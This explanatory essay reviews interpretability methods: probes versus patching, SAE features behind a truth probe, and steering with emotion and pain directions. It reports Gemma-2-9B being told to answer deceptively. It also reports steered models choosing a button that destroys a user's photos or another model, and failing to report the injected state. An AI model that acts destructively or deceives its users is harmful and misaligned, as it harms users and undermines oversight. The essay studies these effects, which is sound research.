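### Counting shapes in images

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and gives each patch a token. It also has an extra token, CLS, which it uses to produce its final answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes, which it eventually did without error.

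One experiment compared an image containing a square and a rectangle with an image containing only the same square. Copying the activations at the square's tokens from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, but only in the middle layers. Those activations must have contained information about the rest of the image. Linear probes on such tokens recovered the total count poorly at these layers.

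In the last layers, the pattern reversed. Probes on the shape tokens were more than 90% accurate, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes on the CLS token also reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, well before patching it had any effect. Huang and Chang suggest that the network is still moving information about the count from the shape tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers.

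The architecture explains part of this. After the last layer, the network uses only the CLS token, so the other tokens can't affect the answer no matter how much information they contain. The opposite mismatch, in which tokens matter but are hard to decode, depends more on the probe. Huang and Chang trained the probe on one randomly chosen shape from each of about 750 images, with 768 activations per token, and a better probe might have found more information.

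Copying the rectangle's middle-layer activations from an image of three shapes into an image of the rectangle alone raised the model's answer to 2 but never to 3. This suggests that the activations held only imprecise information about the number of shapes. A feature search that kept only tokens with accurate probes would have missed these activations.

### Which features of a truth probe matter

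A probe can also mislead researchers about which SAE features matter, even when the direction it uses affects the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively and recorded whether it called each statement true or false.

One ranking of the 16,384 SAE features used $|w\cdot d_j|$, the match between the probe's weights $w$ and the feature's direction $d_j$. The other used the sensitivity of the model's answer to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, an overlap of 12%, compared with less than 1% expected by chance.

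Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers (when 54 features were removed), compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The next table compares sets of 16 features, and its top row shows the whole probe direction.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's own output |
|---|---|---|
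| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not given |
| Features that contribute most to the probe when active | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features with the best-matching directions | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the changes weren't a general breakdown. They weren't a return to honesty either, since in one test 86 of 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

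The paper's title suggests more than this result supports. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so what the probe decoded did affect the model. Ranking features by direction alone failed because a feature can match the probe's direction perfectly but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, 16 features had nearly the full effect. Chen and colleagues ranked economic features by the size of their regression weights, which has the same weakness even if the ranking is only meant to explain the forecast.

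Sensitivity alone was no better a guide than direction alone, which is a reason to be cautious about the gradient attributions in Pleiades. However, the evidence comes from one model, one layer and one SAE. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features.

### A right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one

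In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) asked models to recall a word from earlier in a prompt. In a typical prompt, they set one key to "apple" and, after much filler, another to "banana", then asked for the first key's value. There were about 50 possible answers. The small model Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong word.

On those wrong answers, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, when guessing would give 2%. With twice as much filler, it recovered 39%. Karim and colleagues describe the gap with the ratio

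$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

where $V$ is the correct word, $H$ the final activations and $Y$ the model's choice. By the data processing inequality, the ratio can't exceed 1. A low value means that most of the available information doesn't reach the answer.

Their phrase "present but not used" may be slightly too strong. The final activations determine the model's score for every candidate word, and the right word could often have scored a close second. A probe trained on the mistakes could learn to correct for the model's preference for recent words. In that case, the right word would have influenced the model's scores, but not enough to get the highest one.

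Karim and colleagues got a better idea of where the answer was lost by patching, which means copying activations from successful runs into failed ones. Late attention layers tended to restore the right word, and late feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, tended to corrupt it. They also repeated the right value every 128 tokens in the prompt, which raised the score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 in one long-prompt setting. This shows that the model can do the task when the evidence is close. But repeating the value changes the input, so it doesn't test whether the model had used the information the probe found.

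### Steering emotion and pain

Averaged word vectors could identify both emotions and pain in text, which left it unclear whether the corresponding directions in language models affect the models' behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that when Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its emotion directions, the model's preferences changed, as did how often it misbehaved. Barenholtz expects the best evidence about the model itself to come from steering and from scenarios that change one quantity while keeping the wording almost constant.

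Tagliabue and colleagues used their pain direction to steer 25 models on neutral prompts that ended in "I feel:", such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. Weak steering produced statements of distress, stronger steering produced long lists of self-criticism such as "I am a failure", and the strongest usually produced repetition or nonsense. The models hardly mentioned bodily pain, even when steered with a second version of the direction that by itself favours words for physical pain such as "burning" and "excruciating".

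They then offered steered models a choice of two buttons. Three Qwen models, first fine-tuned to stop denying that they have feelings, picked the destructive button in 51–94% of trials, whether it would erase the user's photos, a different model or the model itself. Without steering, they picked it in 0–5% of trials. Steering with random or fear directions of the same length had much less effect. The strongest evidence that steering didn't simply confuse the models is that the 32-billion-parameter model answered factual questions as well as before, with 69% correct when steered and 68.5% without steering.

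These experiments show that later layers respond to the direction in a fairly specific way. It is less clear that the direction should be called "pain". An animal in pain will make a sacrifice to stop it, but the models chose the harmful button even when they were offered nothing in return. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction disrupts harm avoidance more than it motivates escape.

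*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) repeated part of this work and asked the models what had changed. When the alternative was to turn on a desk lamp, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction and 16–29% under a sadness direction. But it did not name the injected pain in any of the 2,880 steered trials. A probe applied just before the model reported could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. Ferrara had added the directions only to earlier tokens, so the model must have carried the information forward.

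The state could thus be decoded and influenced the model's choices, but it did not affect the model's description of itself. A model can use a feature for one output and not for another, which is a reason to test more than one output. Ferrara also found that the direction's stronger response to harm aimed at the model, which Tagliabue and colleagues had emphasised, held in some early and middle layers but not in late ones.

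Successful steering doesn't identify the model's own unit either. Let $M$ be the score that determines the choice and $g$ the gradient of $M$ with respect to the activations. For a small change,

$$\Delta M \approx \alpha\, g\cdot d$$

so every direction $d$ with the same value of $g\cdot d$ has the same effect. The pain and sadness directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.38, and some of what sadness does may come from this overlap. The model could equally have a unit for low self-worth, say, that both directions partly contain. Large changes depart from this approximation, but they are also further from anything the model does normally.

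### Removing too little or too much

Tiwari and colleagues cite Canby and colleagues for the view that a removal should be complete, leaving none of the target property, and selective, leaving everything else intact. Amnesic probing guarantees only that linear probes can't recover the property. If later layers can still read it in a nonlinear form, the property may look unused when it isn't. Researchers can check for this by training new probes after the removal, including nonlinear ones about as complex as what the later layers could compute.

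Removing more than the property causes the opposite mistake, because damage to something else can look like reliance on the property. One safeguard is to give the labels back, as Elazar and colleagues did. Another is to compare with random directions, but for ablation this test can be much too easy to pass. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random direction accounts for about $1/n$ of the activations' squared length on average. With 2,048 dimensions, as in *Steering the Language Axis*, deleting a random direction removes about 0.05% of the squared length, while the direction under study may account for far more.

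In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted a direction that separates images from text in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. Its accuracy on written navigation puzzles fell by 27.6 percentage points, and its accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 5.6. For a fairer control, they then deleted random directions chosen to remove as much of the activations as the real one did. In this comparison, the extra damage to navigation was 15.2 points for the real direction and −1.9 for the random ones, with a spread of 3.6.

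Giving random steering directions the same length solves that problem, but some directions still disrupt a model more than others. Ferrara therefore rescaled random directions until the size of their effect on the model's next-token probabilities was within 3% of the pain direction's. A researcher testing a "bankruptcy" feature would want a similar control and a check that the model still answers unrelated questions correctly.

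### Redundant pathways

An ablation can have no effect because the model has the same information somewhere else. When Li and colleagues edited a disc at one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer restored the original colour because it could still use unedited information from earlier moves. They had to repeat the edit at every layer from the middle of the network to the end. If they had edited only one layer, they might have concluded that the model didn't use its representation of the board.

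Zhang and colleagues found a likely case in Emu3, another model of text and images. Deleting the image-text direction affected spatial tasks in two separate groups of layers, one early and one late. The two patterns of damage had a correlation of 0.97. They suggest that the model keeps redundant copies.

Researchers can check for backups by intervening at several places together as well as one at a time. If ablating two features together changes the answer but ablating either alone does not, the model probably has a backup. An unchanged answer after ablating one feature at one layer is therefore weaker evidence of whether the model uses the feature than a changed answer. The number of tests grows quickly, since even 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

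### Illusions in a subspace

Researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction $v$:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\,v$$

Patching activations along a direction can produce a convincing effect even if the model doesn't use that direction. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for reports of bankruptcy and 0 for other reports, but later layers ignore it. Another coordinate strongly affects the answer but is always 0, so it carries no information. The source activations are (1, 0) and the target activations are (0, 0).

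If we now patch along the diagonal between the two coordinates, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the formula gives (0.5, 0.5). This moves the second coordinate to a value it never normally takes, and the answer changes as it would if the input described a bankruptcy. The diagonal also predicts bankruptcy perfectly, so it passes both tests, even though the model never uses either coordinate to carry information about bankruptcy to its answer.

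Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023 and found examples of it in language models. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because the search can find such combinations. Researchers can guard against this by patching the whole activation. In the example, this gives (1, 0) and the answer stays the same, which shows a problem with the diagonal. They can also split the direction into the part that later layers read and the part that they ignore, and patch each separately.

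### Causal abstraction on random networks

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious test that compares a network with a complete algorithm. For the question about suppliers, the algorithm might first decide whether the retailer is insolvent and then answer "no" if it is. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They use the map to take the value of "insolvent" from the network's run on one report and insert it into the run on another, then check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

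The score depends heavily on which maps between a network and an algorithm researchers allow. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. They also got perfect scores on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

This can happen when every input produces slightly different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a flexible map can compute from them whether the retailer is insolvent. To carry out a swap, the map only has to find some activations that lead to the desired answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network, much as a powerful probe can memorise random labels.

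Restricting the map, for instance to rotations, makes this harder, but assumes that the network represents its variables linearly. Linear methods can also miss variables that the network does represent. In the first Othello study, a linear probe found very little because it used the wrong labels. Researchers can also fit the same class of maps to networks with random weights and test every map on inputs they didn't use to fit it. If the random networks score as well as the trained one, the high score isn't evidence that the trained network follows the algorithm.
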